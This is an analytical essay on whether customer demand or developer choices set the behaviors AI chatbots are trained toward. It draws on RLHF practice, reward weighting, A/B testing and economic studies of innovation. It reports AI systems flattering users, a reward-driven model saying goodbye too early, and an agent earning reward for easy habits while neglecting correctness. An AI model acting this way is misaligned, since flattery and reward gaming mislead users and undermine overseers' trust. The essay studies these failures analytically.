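# Whether market demand or researcher push determines which AI behaviors get trained

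## How an AI model's behavior is chosen and trained

AI companies train their chatbots how to respond, including when to agree or object, how warm to sound, and which requests to decline. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. The model can praise the plan or point out that the sales forecast has no basis. Its answer depends heavily on which kind of answer scored higher in training, and people at the company set up the scoring. They may have favored praise because customers return to a chatbot that praises them, or criticism because they think a good adviser is frank. Market demand could also have led them to favor criticism, if they expected businesses to pay for frank advice.

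A *behavioral target* is a way of responding that a developer's training rewards, whether or not anyone wrote it down as a goal. Two forces could set these targets. *Market demand*, or demand-pull, steers development toward what customers will use and pay for. *Researcher push*, or technology-push, steers it through the interests, norms and discoveries of the people who build the technology. Each term also refers to the view that its force is the main one.

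Market demand and researcher push seem most likely to diverge on sycophancy and companion behavior. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, by agreement, flattery or one-sided support, at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word more narrowly, for responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a broader test, which checks, among other things, whether the model's praise is proportionate to the merit of an idea. Under that check, enthusiasm for a business plan is sycophantic only if the plan doesn't merit it. *Companion behavior* presents the model as a friend, confidant or partner, and it need not be sycophantic, since a friend can be blunt.

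### From a pretrained model to a released one

OpenAI described its general process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model. The process starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Such a model can continue a business plan as easily as review one.

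Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The company assembles a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and trains the model to produce responses like them. If the sample reviews of business plans all open with a compliment, the model will learn to open its reviews the same way.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, one or more *reward signals* score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can come from checking the answer. An opinion on a business plan can't be checked that way, so its score has to come from someone's judgment. Training on human preferences and training on checkable answers use the same mathematics and differ in their input data, according to Latent Space's *State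 of Post-Training: From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI.

Training on human judgments goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People cannot read every response that a model writes in training, so the company usually collects a limited number of comparisons between pairs of responses and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which one people would prefer. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the reward model gives each response a number r, and

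P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices. The reward model can then score any number of new responses, but it has learned about good business advice only from those choices.

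Raters' choices depend on the instructions they receive. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's researchers write instructions for rating responses to requests that a model should refuse. In a simplified version, raters give a refusal 7 points if it has a short apology and a plain statement of inability, deduct a point for each bad quality such as judgmental language, and give 1 point to anything containing the forbidden content. Where instructions are vague, raters rely on their own views. In one experiment, some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Raters, who are neither customers nor researchers, can therefore set a behavioral target without anyone intending it.

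Once OpenAI has a candidate model, it runs several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations measure mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed sets of prompts.
- Experienced model designers talk with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and judge whether it feels right.
- Safety evaluations look mostly for direct harms by malicious users, and a bad result can block the launch.
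- A/B tests give the new version to a small number of users and compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one.

People at the company then decide whether to launch. By May 2025, OpenAI had gone through this cycle for five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each update combined many small changes that teams had first tested separately.

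### The reward as a weighted sum

A developer rarely relies on one signal. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written specification and liked by users. The simplest way to combine such scores is to add them up, with a weight on each:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ...

Here R is the total reward for a response, each r is the score from one signal, and each w sets how much that signal counts. In the business plan example, with invented numbers, r1 is a grader's score for accuracy and r2 is a reward model's estimate of how much the user will like the answer, both between 0 and 1. Praise scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for liking, while criticism scores 0.9 and 0.5. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5, criticism gets the higher total reward, 1.15 to 0.75. With w2 = 2, praise does, 2.1 to 1.9. Praise gets the higher reward whenever the weight on liking is more than one and a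 half times the weight on accuracy. The company's choice of signals and weights therefore determines the behavior, and it can produce flattery without anyone deciding in favor of it.

Meta trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to a prediction of whether a user would react with a heart emoji (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by expert annotators, and 0.3 on safety. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so the signals were mixed across tasks rather than within each response's score. In a live A/B test on Meta's users, with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised heart reactions by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight raised them by 28%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and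 casual companionship. The tone became more cheerful, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the 0.1 weight and 16% at the 0.3 weight.

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and at the highest setting the model also began to say goodbye too early, sometimes turn after turn. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Developers therefore choose behavior through weights, but the weights can also produce behavior that no one asked for.

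In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a linear reward gave an AI agent separate points for correct answers and for good working habits, such as grounding its answers in evidence. The habits were often easier to learn than correctness, so the model could earn points for them while neglecting correctness. Giving a quality more weight in the reward also does not always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on models that generate formal descriptions of workflows. Extra weight did not improve the targeted quality in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and in a larger Qwen model it worked only partly and had side effects.

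Some developers therefore don't simply add up the scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), from the Chinese platform RedNote, compared a linear reward with a gated one before testing the trained model on live traffic. A gated reward gives points for one quality only if the answer meets a standard on another, so charm, for example, counts for nothing in an inaccurate answer. The designer still has to decide which qualities to make conditional.

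### Where customers and developers come in

Both groups have a way in at nearly every stage.

| Stage | What customers can contribute | What developers decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised examples | Real conversations from which the company selects good responses | Who writes the examples, and what counts as ideal |
| Reward signals | Thumbs, emoji reactions, whether they keep chatting | Which signals to use, the raters' instructions, the written specification |
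| Weights | Nothing directly | How much each signal counts |
| Offline evaluation and expert testing | Conversations that they report or share | Which behaviors to test, and what feels right |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices, usage, retention | Which measures matter, and how large a change |
| Launch | Subscriptions, revenue, complaints | Whether to release, hold back or withdraw |

Customers supply data and developers decide what to do with it, as the right-hand column shows, but market demand can influence those decisions. A developer who sets a weight by hand may be choosing the value that sales require. Han and colleagues gave *retention*, the rate at which users come back, no term of its own in the reward, but they chose the heart emoji as a term partly because it correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was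 associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

An A/B test is another such route. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a forum essay, compares it to the crudest form of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is 1 or 0 and the algorithm updates the model only after a success. A company that releases an update only if retention improves applies the same rule to whole updates. The comparison is sound in principle, but training involves far more steps. Han and colleagues trained for around 10,000 steps, while a company may launch a handful of updates in a year. Selection at launch can favor the more flattering of two candidates, but it would be slow to produce flattery in a model that had none.

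Customers' behavior can change what a chatbot says without any retraining of its language model. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the developers of the chat app Chai trained a separate reward model on 50 million partial conversations, using labels such as how many more messages the user sent and whether the user asked for a new response. For each reply, the chatbot drafted several candidates and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The team evaluated this method by measuring user retention.

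Developers use a written specification to guide how their models behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended its specification, the Model Spec, as guidelines for the researchers and raters who carry out RLHF. It also tests models against the Model Spec with a set of evaluations that Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Anthropic relies on a document it calls a constitution. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had its model Claude write two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Anthropic used conversations that users had reported through the feedback button to test the finished model, not as a reward in training.

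### Intention, signal and veto

The question of who decides how a model behaves has three parts: who intends a behavior, what training signal produces it, and who can veto it. The answers can differ within a single product.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to increase how many people engage with the characters and how much, which directly reflects market demand. Yet the main reward signal came from trained annotators, who compared responses under guidelines that Meta wrote. The team found data on users' behavior too noisy to serve as the main signal. It used only two signals from that data, predictions that a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, to pick training examples. A new version had to pass automated safety evaluations and adversarial testing before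 release, and week-long A/B tests measured its effect on engagement. Both market demand and researchers' choices therefore shaped the characters' behavior, which would be easy to miss from the stated goal or the reward signal alone.

By contrast, OpenAI's stated intention in its Model Spec is to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. The document also says that models should avoid sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the document, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group drawn from many departments approves the result. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a rule in October 2025 that discourages language that could feed isolation or emotional reliance when someone treats the model as a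 companion.

A published specification is good evidence of what a developer wants, or wants the public to think it wants, but weaker evidence of what the training rewarded. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says its models depart from it because training lags behind new text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and does not cover every situation. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a change in behavior that went against the published specification. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but it also warns of a gap between how Claude is meant to behave and how it actually behaves.

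People who had no part in designing a behavior can also veto it. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model that it intended to improve the length of responses, but withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

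## What economists learned from the debate over demand and supply in innovation

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether buyers or builders determine how a technology develops, first for railroads and later for drugs and newspapers. They found evidence for both forces, but they also found that much of the evidence people had relied on couldn't be used to tell the two apart. The second finding is more useful for judging how AI companies choose which behaviors to train.

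### Schmookler's patents

In the 1950s many scholars thought technology grew out of earlier knowledge almost by itself, since every invention builds on previous ones. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, objected that this view didn't explain why a useful idea may appear long after the knowledge it requires, or why many possible ideas never appear. He thought expected costs and profits mostly explained both.

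Schmookler's best case was the American railroads. From the 1840s to the 1930s, patents on railroad equipment rose and fell with investment in railroads and with the price of railroad shares, which he used as a measure of expected profit. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. The order matters because new inventions could also have caused the investment. Patents usually turned up or down one to three years after investment did. Part of that gap was the time the Patent Office took to grant a patent, so Schmookler inferred that inventing and investing moved roughly together. He also checked whether each wave of invention could have caused the next wave of investment, but the lengths of the waves didn't fit that explanation.

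After 1910, investors and inventors both left the railroads because cars and trucks were taking the traffic. This complicates the story, because another invention had reduced the demand for railroad inventions.

Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, extended the argument to comparisons between industries. He counted patents on capital goods, such as machinery, by the industry that would use them, so a new loom counted toward textiles no matter who invented it. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in these patents across up to 23 industries. When Schmookler instead counted patents by the industry that produced the invention, sales accounted for only about 43%. He explained the gap by arguing that firms in fields such as chemicals and electronics invent more than others because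 they have a rich supply of knowledge to draw on, but that demand determines which industries they invent for, since they direct their inventions to whichever industries will pay for them.

Scherer repeated Schmookler's analysis with 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations. Four students read each one to work out where the invention came from and who would use it. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54% of the variation in patents on capital goods. For patents on industrial materials, measures of demand accounted for only 15% to 20%. Schmookler's figures may have been so high partly because his sample leaned toward older trades such as lumber and papermaking.

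Scherer then sorted the inventing industries into seven groups by how rich their knowledge was. Sales alone accounted for 24% of the variation in how many patents an industry produced, and adding the grouping raised that to 81%. An extra million dollars of sales was associated with about eight times as many additional patents in electronics as in mechanical industries. This looks like strong evidence for the supply side, though the grouping isn't purely a measure of supply. Electronics may have had rich knowledge partly because customers had been paying for research on it for decades.

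### Needs and demand

Other researchers studied individual innovations, often by asking managers how the innovations originated. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, review the best-known examples. In interviews published in 1969, Myers and Marquis traced 45% of successful innovations mainly to market factors, 30% to manufacturing needs and 21% to technical opportunities. They added the market and manufacturing figures and classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. In 1974 Utterback pooled several studies and put the share at 60% to 80%.

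Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the most-cited of these studies and judged many of their conclusions invalid. They began with the word "demand", which in economics means the amount that buyers will purchase at each price. Human needs are broader and have no limit. Every product that sells meets some need, so if meeting a need counts as demand-pull, every successful innovation confirms the theory and nothing could refute it. The count by Myers and Marquis comes close to using this broad definition, since it treats a factory's wish to improve its own production as market demand.

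To credit demand with an innovation, a researcher has to show that demand shifted, meaning that buyers became willing to purchase more at the same price. A need that was there all along can't explain why an innovation came when it did. Most of the studies that Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed had not looked for a shift. They had found that successful innovators paid attention to users, which doesn't show that demand had shifted.

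Economists also had to explain why people get some of the things they want long before others. Rosenberg (1974), in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, had already raised this question against Schmookler, who in effect assumed that inventions were available at the same price in every industry. If that were true, only demand would determine where they appeared. But sick people wanted a cure for infections for thousands of years before antibiotics existed. Their desire to recover hardly changed, while knowledge of how to treat infections did. Rosenberg's question was similar to the one Schmookler had asked his own opponents, which was why some knowledge goes unused for so long.

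Finally, the studies often used evidence about commercial success to draw conclusions about invention. Project SAPPHO, a British study that compared successful products with failed competitors in the same market, found that the successful firms understood their users better. This finding helps explain which inventions sell, but it explains much less about where they come from. AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation* makes this point in its summary of the critique. Mowery and Rosenberg denied that demand was sufficient for innovation, not that it was necessary.

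Chidamber and Kon add that the interviews themselves may be unreliable, because managers remember a recent conversation with a customer better than a scientific discovery from decades ago, and may prefer to credit their own reading of the market. A researcher named Casey traced the history of high-fructose corn syrup, a cheap sweetener, through scientific journals and economic records from 1932 to 1972. He found that it came out of medical research on how cells process food, though it would have looked like an obvious response to industry's demand for a sugar substitute. Langrish and colleagues, who studied award-winning British innovations, gave one another the same case histories and still disagreed about what had started each innovation.

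The distinction between needs and demand also applies to AI. A need for honest advice, for example, becomes market demand only if users choose a frank chatbot over a flattering one or pay more for it. Loneliness is far older than chatbots, so it can't by itself explain why a company began to train companion behavior in a particular year. An executive's statement that users wanted a behavior has the same weakness as the interviews with managers.

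### Attempts to combine the two

The economist Giovanni Dosi proposed in the early 1980s that demand and supply matter at different moments. Engineers in a field share a "technological paradigm", which defines the problems worth solving and how to solve them. Shared design concepts are an important part of it, according to Nintil's summary of a later chapter by Dosi and Richard Nelson in the *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*. Within a paradigm, technology improves along a *trajectory*, a path of refinements that each make the next one easier. Science and engineering supply the candidate paradigms, and markets help select among them. Demand can then speed up a trajectory or bend it, but switching to a different one is expensive. RLHF might be part of such a paradigm for chatbots. If so, customers can select only among the behaviors that RLHF and related methods can produce.

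Kline and Rosenberg (1986), in *An Overview of Innovation*, rejected the idea that innovation runs in a straight line from laboratory to market or from market to laboratory, and wrote that such models "badly misspecify" the causes at work. In their own model, a firm sees a possible market, then designs, tests, redesigns and sells a product, and what it learns at each stage can send it back to any earlier one. Designers who get stuck look first to existing knowledge and turn to new research only when that fails. An AI company that tests an update on users and then retrains the model fits this description well. It makes little sense to ask whether demand or research came first in such a loop, but one can still ask which of them changed the product at a given step.

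Thirty years after the critique, Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona (2012), in *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, used statistical methods to map the most influential articles on the subject. The articles supported both demand and research as sources of innovation. They also pointed to a firm's own competences, which allow it to match a technology with a demand. Two firms that face the same customers and read the same research may therefore build different products. The map shows what scholars believe, and their conclusion that both sources matter doesn't predict which will prevail in a given case. To find that out, economists needed cases in which only demand or only research had changed.

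### Larger markets and new drugs

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the American baby boom to test whether larger markets bring more new drugs. Simply comparing markets would mislead, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. Aging avoids most of this problem because, as the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew for reasons unrelated to pharmaceutical science.

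Their theoretical model has room for both sides of the debate. Suppose the maker of the best drug for a disease earns a profit of π a year until a rival brings out a better one, which happens at a rate of n times a year. If the interest rate is r, owning the best drug is worth π / (r + n). Each dollar of research produces δ new drugs on average. Firms keep joining the race until a dollar of research earns back exactly a dollar, so that δπ / (r + n) = 1. Rearranged, this gives the rate of new drugs:

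n = δπ − r

If δπ is smaller than r, nobody does research. Market demand enters through π, which grows with the number and income of patients, and the state of science enters through δ.

The model multiplies profit by research productivity (δ, the number of new drugs per million dollars of research), so neither can do much alone. For example, with invented values of $10 million for yearly profit, 5% for the interest rate and 0.05 for δ, the model gives 0.45 new drugs a year, or about one every two years. If the science is harder and δ is only 0.004, there is no research until yearly profit passes $12.5 million. A large demand can therefore go unmet for a long time, as Rosenberg had pointed out. Schmookler's theory corresponds to the special case in which δ is the same everywhere.

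To measure demand, Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated the share of income each age group spent on each category. They then estimated each category's potential market from 1970 to 2000 by holding those shares fixed and letting only the size and income of the age groups change. They compared these estimates with 5,374 drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration.

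A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs overall and about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The actual market grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market, so the number of new non-generic drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales, which makes these large figures more plausible. The result generally held after controlling for supply-side factors such as advances in biotechnology.

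The timing was more surprising. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet approvals of non-generic drugs tracked the size of the market at the time. Approvals of drugs with entirely new active ingredients also tracked the size the market would reach five years later. Firms had apparently anticipated the aging of the population and begun their research 10 to 20 years ahead.

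Later work found a weaker response. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* estimates that it takes $1.8 billion in extra revenue to bring about one more new chemical entity, and its estimates are consistent with less than a 5% increase in new drugs for a market 10% larger. The direction of the effect seems well established, but not its size. The baby-boom design also doesn't show that demand matters more than science. To isolate demand, Acemoglu and Linn removed all lasting differences in scientific difficulty between the categories, so their estimates don't measure how much those differences matter.

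### A network of industries

A broader test found more support for the influence of researchers and inventors than for that of market demand. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2021) followed 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, linking them by the goods they bought from one another and the patents they cited. To test for demand-pull, she examined whether growth in an industry's sales, or in its customers' sales, was followed by more patents. To test for technology-push, she examined whether new patents, in an industry or among those whose patents it cited, were followed by growth in sales or further invention.

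She found support for technology-push, but not demand-pull, as a driver of growth and innovation. Industries grew faster and patented more after the industries whose inventions they built on became more inventive. The pattern was strongest after 2000.

Hötte's result doesn't overturn the drug study, because the two studies measured demand differently. Hötte used sales, which can rise for many reasons, including a better product, whereas Acemoglu and Linn isolated a change in demand that no drug company had caused. Her data also come in five-year steps, and she tested whether sales in one step predicted patents in the next, so a faster response would be hard to detect. Scherer had found that patents tracked same-year investment at least as well as earlier investment, and drug companies acted before their market had grown. Hötte also cautions that patents capture radical inventions better than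 the spread and use of technology. Patents would seldom record a change in how a chatbot talks.

Walsh's 1984 study of the chemical industry may reconcile some of the disagreement. Walsh found that scientific breakthroughs created new markets, and demand from those markets then led to a long series of smaller improvements.

### Newspaper readers, owners and scientists

Newspapers resemble chatbots more closely than drugs do, since the product is language and the people who make it have opinions. In *What Drives Media Slant*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) asked whether a newspaper's political slant reflects its readers or its owner. They measured slant by phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. In 2005, for example, Republicans called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate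 tax" 195 times. A newspaper whose news pages favored "death tax" and similar phrases counted as leaning right.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the politics of potential readers accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant across 429 daily newspapers. The owner's identity accounted for about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner differed in slant much as their readers differed in politics. To check that newspapers had not converted their readers, the researchers predicted local politics from church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to change. The relationship between readers' politics and slant held.

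Comparing owners, however, cannot reveal a lean that journalists everywhere share, because every newspaper would lean the same way and ownership would appear to make no difference. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore used circulation by zip code to estimate the slant that would earn each newspaper the most money. On average, the actual slant was close to this estimate, which is good evidence against a strong common push from journalists. Still, differences in readers and owners left most of the variation in slant between newspapers unexplained.

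Researchers can also influence a company through the labor market. Schmookler noticed that an employer may fund an idea for profit while its inventors pursue it because they find it interesting. Biologists finishing their postdoctoral training often receive several job offers at once, and the offers that let them do more science tend to pay less than the others made to the same person. Comparing salaries across different people can hide this, because firms that do more science may also hire stronger researchers, who command higher salaries.

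*The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would want from an employer that forbade them to publish. Some wanted none and others wanted a lot, with abler and better-trained scientists wanting more. A company that depends on the most capable researchers therefore has a financial reason to let them work as they like, since it may save on salaries even if no customer cares. But accepting lower pay shows only that researchers value their freedom, not whether they use it to change the product.

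### Three tests for AI behavior

The stronger of these studies suggest what evidence about AI companies should look like.

A *demand test* needs a change in what customers want or will pay for while the developers, their methods and their views stay the same. If the behavioral target then shifts toward what customers favor, demand probably caused the shift. The baby boom provided such a change in demand for drugs. An AI company might provide one by starting to sell the same model to a new group of customers and training it differently for them. The test fails if the company also hires a new team for those customers, or if they came because it had already improved the model.

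A *supply test* needs a change in methods, staff or research findings while customers stay the same. The best cases are discoveries that people made for unrelated reasons, as with corn syrup. A new training technique is weaker evidence if the company developed it to increase sales, because demand may have come first.

These tests can show that each force has an effect, but not which is stronger when the two disagree. That takes a *conflict test*, in which customers favor one behavior, developers favor another, and records show which one the company trained and released. The disagreement has to be recorded before the outcome, or people can reinterpret it afterward. How much the company lost by its choice also matters. If researchers block a flattering model because they expect customers to tire of it, they are forecasting demand, not opposing it. A company that keeps a behavior for months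 while losing customers over it provides much better evidence of researcher push. Conflicts that become public are probably not typical, so a single case shouldn't count for too much.

### How a chatbot differs from a drug or a newspaper

A drug company has to guess what its market will look like in ten years or more, while a developer can change a chatbot's behavior in weeks. Demand can therefore affect a chatbot much faster, and data in five-year steps would miss nearly all the changes. In the drug model's terms, δ is high for behaviors that are easy to train, such as a cheerful tone, so even a modest gain in revenue could be enough to produce them. For behaviors that are hard to train, such as sound judgment about a business plan, even strong demand may produce little improvement for some time.

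Users' ratings can also be used to train the next model, as clicks on a heart were in Meta's experiment, whereas a patient who feels better doesn't change the drug's formula. The click is then both a sign of demand and an input to supply, which makes it harder to change one while holding the other fixed. Economists measure demand by what people give up to get something, and a user who clicks a heart gives up almost nothing. A company that trains on such clicks may end up with a behavior that users rate highly but would not pay for.

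A newspaper prints much the same words for all its readers, but a chatbot can agree with both a conservative and a liberal. Its average slant could be zero while it flatters everyone, so a test of demand has to measure how its answers change from one user to another.

There are also far fewer leading AI labs than newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare hundreds of newspapers and still needed a separate estimate of the most profitable slant to detect a bias that all journalists shared. AI researchers move between the same few companies and read the same research. If they all held the same view of how a model should behave, comparing their labs would not reveal their influence.

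## The case that market demand sets the targets

People who think market demand sets behavioral targets argue that AI companies have spent heavily on their models and need to keep customers to earn the money back. Users tend to reward agreement and warmth with high ratings and repeat visits. A lab that trains its model to please will therefore take users from one that doesn't, whatever the developers at either lab think a good answer looks like. Rozado makes this argument in *The Age of AI Flattery*, attributing flattery mostly to "commercial competition and user choices".

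Some researchers make a weaker claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people who asked for advice about a personal conflict preferred a model that took their side. They concluded that developers "lack incentives to curb sycophancy since it encourages adoption and engagement". WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes the researchers as saying, "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." The missing incentive explains why flattery persists, but not how it got into the model. Proponents of the demand view have proposed two mechanisms for that: managers learn what sells and order it, or the models that please users survive without anyone ordering the behavior.

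### Managers order what sells

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has given the most specific account of user demand shaping training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, Parakhin said that the developers of ChatGPT's memory feature had planned to let users see and edit the profiles it wrote of them. Users reacted angrily to lines such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he wrote. He had argued with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which upset him too. He added that keeping a second, franker model would cost too much.

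If Parakhin is right, customers' anger led directly to a behavioral target. But he had worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI, and OpenAI gave other causes when it explained the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. He was also relying on memory, and similar recollections misled economists who interviewed managers about the origins of their products.

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI and resigned when it began testing ads in ChatGPT. She wrote in *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, which DT Next reprinted from The New York Times, that she expected the first ads to follow the company's principles, which say that ads will not influence answers. She doubted that later ones would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared this to Facebook, which promised users a vote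 on policy changes and later dropped the votes. She also wrote that OpenAI reportedly already optimized for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering, though she was inferring the method and didn't describe an instruction she had seen.

Developers elsewhere have described similar pressure. In *Top Machine Learning Developer Speechless at Simple Question*, Landymore reports on interviews that Amelia Miller, who studies relations between people and AI, held with dozens of developers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "They're here to make money," said an engineer who had worked at several technology companies. Miller found that developers supported guardrails in theory but didn't want to compromise the product. Some wouldn't use AI for emotional support themselves, and the head of one safety lab said AI met "zero percent" of their emotional needs. If demand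 sets the targets, we would expect developers to build companion behavior they wouldn't use. But many of those interviewed were unsure whether the behavior was bad, so the interviews don't show that customer demand overrode firm objections from developers.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users saw sycophancy as a deliberate choice to keep people engaged and subscribed. These users had no inside knowledge, though, and selection could produce the same behavior without any such choice.

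### Selection without an order

*AI friends too cheap to meter*, an essay on jasmi.news, says, "No corporate malice is necessary." It compares chatbots to video and discussion sites that lead people toward strange beliefs even though no engineer there wants to spread them.

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, took a similar view of the GPT-4o update. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes posts in which he called the flattery "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls", not a mistake peculiar to OpenAI, and said he saw the same thing in Microsoft's Copilot. In another post he wrote that the models had "a mandate to be a people pleaser at all costs", which sounds more like an order than a side effect of testing.

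Days later Shear put more of the blame on training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, quotes him as saying that a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may cheat without doing much harm, whereas a model rewarded on user metrics "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". Such a reward acts at every step of training, so it can work much faster than an A/B test. According to OpenAI, both user-based rewards and A/B tests contributed to the April update, so the tests were probably not the only cause.

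The commentary also points out that what suits the typical user may not be best on average. Suppose 95 of 100 users slightly enjoy a flattering answer and the other five make a ruinous decision because of it. A count of preferences favors flattery 95 to 5, even if the harm to the five far outweighs the pleasure of the rest.

The forum essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* gives two reasons why a company might select for retention rather than helpful answers: helpfulness is harder to measure, and it is less directly connected to quarterly earnings. A more capable model would also keep users, but capability is difficult to improve. It is easier to leave a user's mistake uncorrected, end each answer with a suggested follow-up question, or avoid saying "I don't know" in case the user tries a competitor.

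The essay's claim that retention is the main measure in these tests is only a guess. Its best evidence is that OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025 and put Statsig's founder in charge of technology for OpenAI's applications. The essay also acknowledges that an A/B test yields only one bit of information per proposed update, whether to launch it, and that such tests had probably done little to shape models' behavior by then.

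### How fast selection could work

A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the speed. Suppose a lab prepares five candidates for each release, tries them all on users and launches the one with the best retention. The candidates differ by chance in both retention and flattery, and the correlation between the two is 0.3, so more flattering candidates tend to keep users somewhat better. Both are measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much the candidates differ from one another.

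The best of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's flattery rises by only 0.3 of that, because the correlation is 0.3:

expected rise in flattery per release = 0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35

If the next five candidates vary around the winner and nothing counteracts the trend, the expected rise in flattery after five releases is about 1.7 standard deviations. The model would then be more flattering than about 96% of the candidates the lab could have drawn for the first release.

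The staff could easily miss this. Flattery accounts for only 9% of the variation in retention (0.3 squared), and in about 36% of releases the winner would be less flattering than the model it replaced. The lab's charts would show each launch only as an improvement in retention.

Small changes to the process make a large difference.

| Process | Average change in flattery per release | After five releases |
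| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of five by retention, correlation 0.3 | +0.35 | +1.7 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.1 | +0.12 | +0.6 |
| One candidate, launched only if it beats the current model on retention | +0.12 | +0.6 |
| An exact sycophancy test removes the most flattering of the five first | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| The same, but the test's scores correlate only 0.5 with real flattery | +0.14 | +0.7 |
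| Testers veto any winner more than one standard deviation more flattering than the current model | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| The same, but managers overrule half of the vetoes | +0.15 | +0.7 |

The sycophancy test works because it removes the candidate most likely to win by flattery, and the lab loses little retention by using it. The expected gain in retention falls by about a fifth, from 1.16 to 0.93 standard deviations per release. The test blocks about a quarter of releases, and each time the lab keeps its current model.

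*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* proposed giving OpenAI's expert testers a veto of this kind, because the company had set aside their doubts when it launched the April update. The post mortem was responding to an explanation in which OpenAI had already promised to block launches over a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good. In the example, keeping such a promise every time stops the drift, but keeping it half the time leaves more than 40% of the drift.

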